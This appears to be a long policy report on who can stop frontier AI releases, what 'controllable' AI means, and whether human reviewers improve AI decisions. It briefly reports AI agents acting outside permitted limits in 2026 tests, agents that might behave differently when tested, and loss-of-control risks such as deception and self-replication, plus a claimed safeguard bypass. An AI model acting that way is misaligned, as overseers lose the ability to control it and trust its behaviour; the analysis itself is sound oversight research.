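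*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) shows that the two sides described the danger very differently. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said that a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had shown how to bypass Fable's safeguards and use it as a cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the fault or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes a narrow bypass that turned up a few minor, known flaws, which other public models could find without one. O'Brien reports that the security expert Alex Stamos, who reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research, agreed with Anthropic.

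The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a particular company now needs an export licence. It had regularly sent such letters to chip makers that sell to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the letter cited a rule about military intelligence in a few named countries but applied to foreigners everywhere. It is also doubtful that someone who types a question and reads the answer has received an export, because the model's weights never leave Anthropic's servers.

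Courts have little room to correct such an order. Congress exempted export controls from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the law judges normally use to overturn arbitrary agency decisions. A company can still argue that an order is unconstitutional or exceeds the department's powers, and one firm, Legion Legaltech, sued on 23 June. There was little review inside the government either. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a congressional committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

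Commerce let a small group of security organisations use Mythos again after two weeks and lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). The public record does not show whether the government prevented a serious danger, which Anthropic then fixed, or shut down a popular product for 18 days over a minor one, because the letter gave no details of the danger.

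### Approval without a law

The government intervened at OpenAI as well as Anthropic. In late June OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to roughly 20 customers whom the administration had approved. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, complained that officials were choosing who got access company by company, with "No law. No process. No oversight." Two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that by July the administration was dictating which organisations could use the newest models, though a White House official said that the administration did not approve releases.

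The White House finished its framework for voluntary testing in August but had still not published it a month later, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a de facto licensing system and notes that outsiders cannot tell which models it covers. Developers can hardly prepare for a test they do not know, and voters cannot judge whether officials applied it fairly.

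In public the administration still preferred self-regulation. At the end of September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, whose AI division is xAI, signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which relies on independent audits and internal controls, according to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. They have since agreed to hire an external auditor and form an internal safety-monitoring team by 31 December 2026. By the end of January they will set minimum standards for technical controls and "aim" to have an independent committee of the board review compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. An auditor may well find problems that the company missed, but the company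 hires the auditor and still decides whether to release the model.

### Three states require disclosure

American states have passed binding laws that mostly require developers to disclose their safety practices and serious incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to the trade publication The Paypers in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to also require annual independent audits, which begin in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July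 2026).

None of these laws lets a regulator refuse a release, though New York came close. The bill its legislature passed in 2025 would have prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul had that clause removed in negotiations before the law was finalized.

Disclosure still constrains developers somewhat. If a developer publishes a threshold and then ignores it, regulators, journalists and injured people can use that as evidence against it. But a developer can comply by publishing a weak policy and following it, and a report filed 72 hours after an incident does not help the people the incident harmed.

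The European Union has gone further, giving the European Commission something close to a power to stop a model. Under the AI Act, the Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The EU's Court of Justice can review the fine.

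### Bills that would let Washington say no

Congress is considering similar powers. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would each set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Anthropic had earlier circulated its own draft, which Politico published on 16 October and The Next Web described in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026).

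| | Who could stop a release | On what showing | Who tests the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export-control letter, June 2026 | The Commerce Department | None that it made public | No fixed tester; a partner company reportedly supplied the evidence |
| Anthropic's draft bill | A court, at the government's request | An imminent catastrophic risk | Evaluators, who would need no licence |
| FRONTIER Act | The government | That the model is dangerous, without binding federal safety standards | Independent organisations |
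| MONITOR Act | The regulator, by withholding approval | None; the developer must obtain approval before release | Independent organisations |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | The Commerce Secretary | That the model seems unacceptably dangerous | Government evaluators inside the company |
| California, New York and Illinois | Only the developer | None | The developer, with a yearly outside audit in Illinois from 2028 |

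The burden of proof matters more than which official decides. Suppose tests of a new model are inconclusive, and experts put the chance that it could help terrorists make a virus at 10 percent. Under MONITOR, the regulator could withhold approval until the developer had better evidence. Under Anthropic's draft, the government would probably lose in court, because a 10 percent chance is hard to present as an imminent catastrophe, and the model would go on sale. If the experts' fears were groundless, MONITOR would have delayed a useful product needlessly, but a delay can be reversed, unlike an epidemic.

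The proposals also differ in when a judge would be involved. In Anthropic's draft, a judge decides before the government can block anything, which protects developers from the kind of order imposed on Fable but may take too long if the danger is real. Under the three bills, the government acts first, and a developer could then ask a court to overturn an arbitrary decision, unless Congress provided otherwise. A sensible compromise might let officials stop a model immediately for a few weeks but require them to convince a judge to keep it off the market longer.

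The SAFE AI Act would intervene earliest in a model's life. Government evaluators would test models before the company used them, even internally. The government's AI testing centre could also limit how fast capabilities grow and require meaningful human oversight of development, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. The Commerce Secretary's power to issue emergency orders halting a model would take effect almost immediately, but most of the act would take effect only after 18 months.

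The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, and would pause advanced AI development. This would take the most important decision, whether to build such systems at all, away from developers and regulators. The main advantage of a ban is that it is hard to weaken in individual cases. It also means that no official would have to stand up to a powerful company. But legislators would have to define the forbidden traits in advance. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (Reason magazine, November 2026) argues that the definitions would cover systems that people already use.

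*The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026) points out that any of these bills would have to survive a veto by a president who favours light regulation. That president's administration has already switched off two models without a new law.

### Amodei's plan and the charge of regulatory capture

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has asked for more state power than his company's draft bill would have granted. Days before the June letter, he wrote that government should be able to block a model that outside assessment had shown to be too risky, with protection against political favouritism. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposed letting the government block risky training as well. His plan would also make risk assessments and outside testing mandatory and place evaluators inside the companies. Developers would have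 to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

The waiting period addresses a danger that a release rule does not. If each model helps build its successor, a company could go through several generations before outsiders had properly tested the first. Four 90-day waits would take almost a year, which would give evaluators time for testing, but this helps only if they have enough staff and access to use it.

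Anthropic's proposals met with "a chilly reception" outside the company, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026). Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry was shaping regulation to serve itself. A developer with revenue of $50 billion could easily pay a $20 million testing bill, but the same bill could bankrupt a start-up. If the proposed rules keep new competitors out, there may be fewer and more powerful developers, which is also a safety problem.

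One way to reduce that burden is to exempt smaller developers, as New York's law does by applying only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. A similar threshold in a federal law would spare start-ups, but not a mid-sized rival. It would also leave a gap, since a small company could still train a dangerous model.

Companies can also capture regulation by making it too weak. Safety advocates considered Anthropic's draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, in wording that Anthropic later called "not precise enough". Critics who fear capture have more reason to worry about that draft than about Amodei's letter, in which he asks for powers that could stop Anthropic's own training runs. In either case, Anthropic's motive proves little about whether a rule is good, which depends on whom it would burden and which dangers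 it would prevent.

### How to tell who decides well

So far, each side can cite a case in its favor. Anthropic held Mythos back before any official asked it to, and the government later blocked Fable on evidence it did not publish. Neither case shows whether developers or the government would decide better over many releases.

Catastrophes are too rare to be a good test of whether a decision-maker is careful. Suppose a careless decision-maker approves 20 models, each with an independent 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that none of them causes one is 0.99²⁰, or about 82 percent, so the careless decision-maker will most likely have the same clean record as a careful one.

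More frequent and less serious errors would provide better evidence of whose judgment to trust. Before each release, the developer's safety staff, an independent auditor and government evaluators could study the same model and separately write down which dangerous abilities it has, how easily someone could get round its safeguards, and whether they would release it. A year later, anyone could compare those predictions with what users and security researchers had found. If the developer's staff had missed 12 serious weaknesses over ten models and the government's evaluators had missed four, that would be good evidence for giving the evaluators more power, provided they had not simply objected to everything.

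Unnecessary delays must therefore count too, but they are harder to measure because nobody sees what a blocked model would have done. Evaluators could learn from models they wanted to block that were released anyway, in another country or after an appeal. If most of those models caused no trouble and later tests found no hidden danger, the evaluators were probably too strict.

Another useful test is whether each party ever decides against its own interest. A developer that has released dozens of models and never delayed a profitable one, despite several warnings from its own staff, is probably not using its authority to protect the public. A government would pass the test if it applied the same published standard to approve a model from a company it dislikes, or to block one from a company it favours. The June order fails this test as far as outsiders can tell, because the government reportedly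 had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities and never published a standard that would explain the difference in treatment.

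## What makes an AI system controllable

An order to stop an AI system works only if whoever receives it can carry it out. Anthropic could obey the Commerce Department within hours because Mythos and Fable ran on its own servers. Frameworks often require AI to be "controllable", but they use the word in at least three senses, and a system may be controllable in one sense but not another. The word can mean that a person can intervene in what a system does, that the system responds to human reasons, or that a state or society can govern the technology as a whole.

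Our bank now uses an AI agent to chase overdue loans. The agent reads customers' accounts and messages, sends letters, changes repayment plans, freezes cards and passes debts to a collection agency. It takes 600 actions an hour. A reviewer needs 30 seconds to check each action, so one reviewer can check 120 an hour, or a fifth of them. The reviewer has a stop button, but the agent takes two minutes to stop and completes another 20 actions in that time. These numbers are invented to illustrate a real problem. Kozlovski, a researcher at Delft University of Technology, writes that people are expected to supervise systems that work at a pace and scale far beyond human capabilities.

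### Intervening in what the system does

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC define an AI system as controllable if a controller, meaning an authorised human or another external agent, can intervene in how it functions. The definition comes from their AI vocabulary standard, ISO/IEC 22989, and *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), their specification TS 8200, adopts it.

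A highly automated system can still be controllable in this sense. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022) reserves "autonomous" for a system that can change its own goal or intended area of use without outside intervention, control or oversight. Our agent is not autonomous by that definition, however fast it works, because the bank sets its goal. It would be autonomous if it could start selling insurance without anyone's permission.

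Under TS 8200, a system is controllable if it meets two conditions:

- It can show its state to the controller well enough for the controller to control it. The bank's agent might list every letter it has sent and every card it has frozen.
- It can accept and carry out the controller's instructions, so that its state changes. When the reviewer presses "stop", the agent goes from running to stopped.

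ISO/IEC also recommend that each state last long enough for someone to test it or act on it. Our agent changes state every six seconds, but the reviewer needs thirty. Its designers could help by having it pause after finishing each customer's file.

Before a person can intervene, control often has to pass to them from the software or a colleague. A system's interface has control points, such as switches or functions, where a controller can apply commands. In a transfer of control, the old controller releases a set of these points and the new one takes them over. The transfer alone doesn't change what the system is doing. For example, if a reviewer takes over an AI agent's control point for letters but not the one for repayment plans, the agent will go on changing plans.

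The handover can itself cause problems, because the reviewer may believe the letters have stopped when a dozen are still queued. ISO/IEC classes every uncertain state as unsafe, so the two minutes after the reviewer presses the button count as unsafe unless the screen shows which actions are still being carried out.

Controlling a system also takes time and energy and has side effects. If stopping the agent costs the bank $2,000 in late collections and a fault would cost $10,000, a reviewer who considers only money should stop it when the chance of a fault exceeds 20 percent. If a stop costs only $200, the threshold falls to 2 percent. Reducing the cost of stopping a system therefore lets people stop it earlier, on weaker evidence.

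TS 8200 expressly leaves open who or what the controller is, so a program that monitors the agent and halts it would qualify, as would the circuit breakers in China's frameworks. Automated control makes engineering sense because software can react in milliseconds, but a bank could meet this definition without employing anyone to supervise its agents. Humans have final authority only if a person can overrule the monitoring program and no AI system can overrule that person. Controllability does not ensure human oversight, though ISO/IEC seem right to call it a technical prerequisite, since nobody can oversee a system that does not respond to commands.

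The specification defines an "out of control state" just as narrowly, as one in which a system cannot receive or carry out feasible instructions, perhaps because a connection has failed. An agent that freezes the wrong cards but obeys every command is not in that state. An article in ERCIM News, the magazine of a European computing research consortium, proposes a definition of "controllable AI" that would cover this fault. It requires that people can detect when a system deviates too far from its target behaviour, and then recalibrate it or shut it down. But somebody has to choose the target, and if the bank's target is to recover as much money as possible, an agent that sends daily demands to a woman in intensive care has not deviated from it.

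### Responding to human reasons

That agent seems out of control in some sense even though its stop button works. The idea of meaningful human control, which Wang and Liu rely on in their argument about trust, is meant to explain why. The campaign group Article 36 introduced the term in 2013 in the debate about autonomous weapons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) gave it a detailed philosophical basis in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They point out that a person can be in the loop and control very little, for instance if their job is to press a button by reflex whenever a light goes on.

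Their account has two necessary conditions. The first, *tracking*, requires a system's behaviour to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. A system that gets the right result meets this condition only if it would have acted differently if the reasons or the facts had been different.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate this with software that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It classified new pictures correctly, but only because most of the wolves stood in snow. It would have labelled a husky in snow as a wolf. Our bank's agent might likewise stop sending demands to an 83-year-old woman in hospital because it sends fewer letters to everyone over 80. The bank would see nothing wrong until a 30-year-old in the same ward kept receiving demands.

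The theory leaves open which reasons are relevant, and much depends on this. They need not be the operator's, and could be those of a designer or a legislator. For example, a self-driving car should follow the public traffic rules rather than its owner's private interpretation of them. Someone must still decide how far a customer's illness outweighs the bank's interest in being paid, so two people could accept the tracking condition and disagree about whether our agent meets it.

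The other condition, *tracing*, requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system be in a position to understand what it can do, how it may affect the world, and that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects. That person doesn't have to be present when the harm occurs. Similarly, a drunk driver may be unable to drive safely at the moment of a crash, but is responsible because they chose to drink earlier.

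The same person must have both kinds of understanding, and in our bank example they are split. The developer's engineers know that the agent ignores messages about illness, but assume that the bank deals with those cases. The bank's head of collections knows she will have to answer for the agent, but believes that it takes every message into account. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same gap between programmers who know a weapon's limits and commanders who overestimate it. Training the head of collections would close the gap without changing the software.

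Tracking can also improve without better software. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest giving self-driving cars separate lanes if they cannot deal safely with cyclists. Similarly, our bank could send every customer who mentions illness to a human employee, provided a simple filter can identify most of these customers.

Meaningful human control does not guarantee good behaviour. A commander may carry out an unlawful attack by knowingly using a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war. On this account, the commander controls the weapon and is culpable. I think this would be a strength of the theory in court, because a bank that deliberately used its agent to hound sick customers could not plead that it had lost control of the agent.

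The theory also treats control from a distance as real control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reject the view of some critics of autonomous weapons that an operator must decide on each attack shortly before it happens, though they doubt that existing military procedures prepare commanders well enough. A car's airbag lends some support to their view. It inflates in a few hundredths of a second, too fast for a driver to intervene, but it responds to a crash as its designers intended, and they understand it and expect to answer for it. The airbag therefore comes close to meeting both of their conditions, while the bank's agent meets neither despite having a working stop button.

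*Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025), a review of this research, goes further and makes "human controllability" a prerequisite for future AI systems. It requires mechanisms for human control inside the system's architecture, interactions that help people understand the system, and development in which controllability keeps up with intelligence. Under the last requirement, for example, a bank could not launch an agent first and work out how to control it later.

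They also scale human control to the level of risk, but insist that any decision a human makes must take effect. For example, a doctor has no real authority over an AI diagnosis if the software restores it after the doctor rejects it.

Liu and Xu also acknowledge that meaningful human control has no universally accepted definition, and that its vagueness makes it hard to use in law. A regulator could check whether an agent has a control mechanism and whether staff understand it, but it is much less clear how an inspector could tell from a single product whether controllability is keeping up with intelligence.

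### Permission to use the button

Crick proposes three tests of human involvement: controllability, authority and contestability. If any is missing, having a human in the loop can conceal that an organisation has handed the decision to the machine.

Crick treats control as a property of the machine and the organisation together. It depends on what the responsible person knows, how much time they have, whether they understand how the system fails, and whether the organisation's rules let them intervene. An override that staff are discouraged from using provides little assurance. Crick also warns that institutions may come to treat human hesitation as a defect to design away.

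Rules can delay a stop far more than technology does. If the reviewer needs a manager's approval to stop the agent, and the manager takes 20 minutes to reply, the agent completes 200 more actions before it receives the command. Letting the reviewer stop the agent without asking would prevent those 200 actions and require no engineering work, while cutting the stopping time from two minutes to one would prevent only 10.

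Contestability concerns the customer. People may not know that AI influenced a decision about them, and a general account of how the system works may not help them understand their own case. Crick therefore treats notice, reasons, challenge and redress as part of the system, alongside monitoring and technical intervention. This protects the customer and also helps the bank. The woman in hospital knows the letter is wrong before any reviewer does, so if her complaint reaches somebody who can stop the agent, the bank may catch the fault sooner.

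### Losing control

Loss of control is a more extreme failure. The European Commission's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, defines it as the risk of "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The possible causes it lists include deception, self-replication and resistance to having a goal changed. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code as a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the AI Act. Developers who sign must always assess the risk of loss of control, along with those of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation.

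The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, set up by the UN General Assembly, has a similar definition. According to its *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), humans have lost control if they cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. The panel's "constrain" is a different power from the EU's "modify". Our bank rents its model and cannot retrain it, but it can constrain the agent by removing its access to customers' cards. If the developer went bankrupt, perhaps nobody could modify the model, but the bank could still constrain the agent and switch it off.

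Both definitions include the word "reliably", so stopping a system once is little evidence that it is controllable. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, reports that AI agents acted outside their permitted limits during tests in 2026. The panel notes that stopping those agents does not show that humans will keep control of more capable ones, though it does not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is.

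### Governing the technology as a whole

Politicians often use "human control" more broadly, to mean a society's ability to keep AI within bounds. This depends on laws, inspectors and cooperation between governments as well as on stop buttons. UN Secretary-General António Guterres, for example, said in February 2026 that the new panel aimed to "make human control a technical reality", according to Arab News' *UN panel aims for ‘human control’ of AI* (2026). The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI suggests that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security, because a local failure could spread across national borders.

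Zeng Yi, an AI professor at Renmin University in Beijing, takes a similar view in *面对AI“越界” 各国如何携手守住边界？* (2026), a report by the Chinese local broadcaster 青州广电. He says that whether people lose control of AI still depends on how they guard against its risks. He doubts that companies can do this alone, since they do not fully know the latest risks. He wants neutral bodies between companies and governments to test systems.

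A country can lack control over AI even if every company can stop its own agents. Suppose 20 banks run the same debt agent with the same fault. If each agent completes 20 more actions after its bank receives an order to stop, that makes 400 in all. But if the regulator first needs an eight-hour working day to find out which banks use the agent, the 20 agents take 96,000 actions during that day. A register of agents would therefore save more time than a faster way to stop them. TC260's third framework would help with this, since 青州广电 reports that it calls for each agent to have a unique identity. Zeng thinks this would also make it easier to trace which agents took part in an incident.

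### One agent, different verdicts

The table applies these definitions to the bank's agent. The stop button works, but the agent takes no account of illness, its reviewer needs a manager's permission to stop it, and its letters to customers do not include instructions for appealing.

| Definition | Verdict | Main reason | What could change the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC | Controllable | The agent shows its actions and obeys commands | A failed connection to the stop button |
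| ERCIM News | Depends on the target | Hounding sick customers may be consistent with the bank's target | A target that includes fair treatment |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Not under meaningful human control | It fails both tracking and tracing | Sending illness cases to staff, and training the head of collections |
| Liu and Xu | Prerequisite not met | Staff can stop the agent but misunderstand it | Clear information about what the agent ignores |
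| Crick | Fails on authority and contestability | The reviewer needs permission, and customers have no route of appeal | A right to stop without asking, and a working complaints process |
| EU code of practice and UN panel | Control not lost | People can still direct, limit and shut down the agent | Stop commands that sometimes fail |
| Control by the state | Unknown | It depends on whether a regulator can find and stop every copy | A register of agents |

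The bank could truthfully tell a regulator that its agent is controllable, while a customer could fairly complain that nobody is really in control of it. If a law requires AI to be "controllable" without defining the term, the ISO/IEC definition would probably become the working one, because a company can quickly demonstrate a stop button.

Tracking is harder to demonstrate, but it can be done. The bank could send the agent 100 pairs of invented messages, identical except that in one message of each pair the customer reports being in hospital. If the agent treats both messages alike in 95 pairs, it is not responding to illness. This test would show whether the agent responds to the reasons the bank claims to care about, but not which reasons ought to count.

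### Why reversibility matters more than a stop button

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have a way for people to stop them. A stop button prevents more harm if people learn early that something is wrong.

If one in 50 of the agent's actions is wrong, the agent makes 12 mistakes an hour. Suppose the reviewer checks a random fifth of all actions, recognises every mistake among them, and can now stop the agent without asking permission. On average, the agent will have made five mistakes over 25 minutes by the time the reviewer comes to one. Reading that action takes half a minute and stopping the agent takes two minutes, during which the agent makes another half a mistake, for a total of 5.5. A button that worked instantly would prevent only 0.4 of these mistakes, or about 7 percent. If the bank could undo nine in ten of the agent's actions, about 0.55 of a mistake would remain,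 a reduction of 90 percent.

A faster stop button helps more when every action suddenly starts going wrong. About 10 bad actions then get through before the reviewer has found and read one, and another 20 while the agent stops. An instant button would cut the total from 30 to 10. Being able to undo nine in ten would cut it from 30 to three.

Undoing mistakes takes records and work. In the first example, the bank would have to look through about 275 actions to find the five or six bad ones, which would take one person a little over two hours. Some actions can only be partly undone. The bank can unfreeze a customer's card, but it can't give back the train journey they missed because the card didn't work.

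A delay can give people time to cancel an action before it becomes irreversible. The bank can't recall a letter once it is posted, but it could hold each one for two hours first. In that time the agent makes 24 mistakes, and the chance that the reviewer sees none of them is 0.8²⁴, or about 0.5 percent. The reviewer would therefore almost always discover the fault before the bank posted the first bad letter. Every customer would wait two hours longer for a letter, which hardly matters for overdue loans but would matter a lot for fraud warnings.

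Where a delay won't help, the bank can require approval. If 60 of the agent's 600 hourly actions are irreversible, the reviewer can check all 60 in half an hour and use the other half hour to check 60 of the remaining 540. A person then makes the final decision on every irreversible action, with no extra staff. 青州广电 reports that TC260's third framework calls for mandatory human approval at key decision points, to prevent high-risk operations. Irreversibility would be a sensible way to identify those points. The bank's payment and mailing systems should hold each irreversible action until the reviewer approves it, because an agent that sorts its own actions could label an irreversible one as routine.

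The stop button is still necessary, because without one the agent would go on making mistakes as fast as the bank corrected them. For the most dangerous systems, reversal may also be impossible, since a single irreversible action could be the catastrophe. The only safe course then is to prevent the system from taking that action.

### What a regulator could measure

The *time to stop* should run from the first harmful action to the last, rather than from the moment somebody presses the button. A regulator could plant a harmless fault in a copy of the agent, without warning the reviewer, and time how long the bank takes to notice the fault and halt the agent. ISO/IEC state that the effectiveness of control can be tested, but a short run of successful tests proves little. After 20 successful stops in a row, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14 percent.

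Such drills are good evidence about ordinary faults but much weaker evidence about a capable agent that behaves differently when tested. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI leaves open whether today's safeguards will work once agents can understand and plan around them.

To measure the *share of actions that are reversible*, an inspector could pick 100 actions from the agent's log and ask the bank to undo them in a test copy of its systems. The share alone is easy to manipulate. An agent with 60 irreversible actions out of 600 scores 90 percent, but if it also looks up 600 account balances for no reason, it scores 95 percent while doing as much permanent harm. The regulator should therefore also count irreversible actions per hour and assess how bad the worst of them could be.

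*Authority to intervene* depends partly on written rules, such as who may stop the agent without asking anyone. An inspector would learn more from the bank's records by checking how often reviewers stopped the agent last year, how long managers took to restart it, and what happened to the reviewers who turned out to be wrong. If one of them lost a bonus over a false alarm, the others have probably learned not to stop the agent.

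## Whether human reviewers catch AI errors

A human reviewer who can correct an AI system's mistakes can also overturn its correct answers, so even a careful reviewer may make the results worse overall. Rules that give a person the final decision usually assume that the person will improve the results.

Suppose a bank's model decides 1,000 loan applications and gets 50 wrong. A reviewer reads every file and corrects 40 percent of the errors, or 20, but also wrongly overrides 5 percent of the 950 correct decisions, or about 48. The bank ends up with about 78 errors instead of 50. These numbers are invented, but the problem is general. Even a low rate of wrongful overrides added more errors than the reviewer fixed, because the model made 19 times as many correct decisions as errors.

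Let *e* be the AI's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of its correct outputs that the reviewer overturns. Review reduces the number of errors only if

c × e > f × (1 − e)

A reviewer reduces total errors only if *ce* > *f*(1 − *e*), where *e* is the model's error rate, *c* is the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and *f* is the share of its correct decisions that the reviewer spoils. With *e* = 0.05, *c* = 0.4 and *f* = 0.05, the reviewer corrects 2 percent of all decisions and spoils 4.75 percent. Solving for *e* gives *e* > *f* / (*c* + *f*), so this reviewer helps only if the model errs in more than about 11 percent of cases. If the model got 200 of a bank's 1,000 applications wrong, the reviewer would fix 80 and spoil 40, leaving 160 errors. As a model improves, its reviewers have to improve too, or they will eventually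 make its results worse.

The formula treats all errors as equally harmful. If the errors the reviewer fixes do three times as much harm as those the reviewer introduces, the left side triples to 6 percent and the review becomes worthwhile.

Reviewers can fail in two ways. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong, which makes *c* small. *Algorithm aversion* is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is good, which makes *f* large. The EU's AI Act mentions only automation bias by name, but when a system is usually right, algorithm aversion can easily cause more errors than automation bias.

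### Professionals who overrode good and bad advice alike

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran with 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Germany and Italy.

The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public to act as applicants. Each applicant added up numbers for five minutes. In a separate game, each received a loan of 100 units that grew to 300, and chose how much to pay back. They then trained models to predict which applicants would do well. A "generic" AI used gender and nationality among other facts, and favoured men and Germans. A "fair" AI left out gender and nationality.

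In the summer of 2023, each professional chose between two applicants 12 times. The bankers decided whom to lend to and the others whom to hire, and they earned more if the applicant they chose did well. A third worked without AI, a third with the fair AI and a third with the generic one. The researchers told those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

Even when the AI's recommendation most strongly favoured one applicant, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. They followed the generic AI as readily as the fair one, despite the warning. The generic AI shifted their choices against women and Italians. Male professionals favoured women when working without AI, but favoured men when using the generic AI. The fair AI removed the gender bias, although German professionals who used it still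 preferred Germans.

The professionals' independence also cost them money. Bankers with the generic AI got back 109.8 units for every 100 they lent, hardly more than the 109.1 that bankers without AI got. The bankers with the generic AI would have got 119.8 if they had followed every recommendation.

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a conference paper on the same experiment, attributes these results to algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. Under the formula, if reviewers overturn correct and incorrect outputs at the same rate, *c* equals *f*, and review helps only if the AI is wrong more than half the time. The experiment compared fair advice with unfair advice, not correct with incorrect, but the repayments suggest that the professionals could not tell correct advice from incorrect very well either.

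This was a hard test for the professionals because they had no information about an applicant beyond what the generic AI had. A loan officer who can phone an applicant or ask for a payslip has a better chance of finding a real error. Only a few euros were at stake, too. In follow-up interviews, 13 of the professionals said they wanted guidance on when to override the AI and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well. They also tended to put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, so staff probably won't reliably resist a biased model that their bank profits from.

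People sometimes defer to AI much more. In a University of Washington experiment, participants chose three of five candidates to interview, with simulated AI advice that was neutral, moderately biased or severely biased by race. Their choices mirrored the bias, according to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*. The four qualified candidates had equal credentials, which may partly explain the difference from the European result, since people with no other reason to prefer one candidate will more readily follow the AI's advice.

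### Better than people alone, worse than the AI alone

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95 percent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, the arrangement many frameworks call for.

People working with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, a unit that makes results from different tasks comparable. But they did worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23. Where people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed both, beating people alone by 0.46. Where the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54.

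Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust their own judgement. One team tested people on two tasks, identifying birds and spotting fake hotel reviews, using the same interface and an equally accurate AI for each. People were good at identifying birds but bad at spotting fake reviews, and they improved on the AI only when identifying birds.

Most of those systems predate today's chatbots, so *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find experiments on generative AI and extract the results, which produced data from 420 papers. The pattern was the same as in the earlier analysis. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53, but in the 171 comparisons that also measured the AI alone, they did 0.35 worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each step, so some of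 the data may be wrong. But the two analyses share few papers, which makes their agreement fairly convincing.

This section covers only peer-reviewed papers, so most of the models they studied are older than those people use now. Review is probably harder with newer models, because they make fewer errors for reviewers to fix and give more correct answers that reviewers might wrongly change.

In two trials, doctors using AI also did not clearly outperform the AI alone. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76 percent and those without it scored 74 percent, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors did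 better with AI than with conventional resources, whether they consulted the AI before or after forming their own opinion, but did not clearly do better than the AI alone.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians 16 multiple-choice questions each about skin disease. The physicians answered, saw the AI's answer with passages from its sources, and could then change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent.

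| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Diagnosing written cases, 2024 | 74% | about 90% | 76% |
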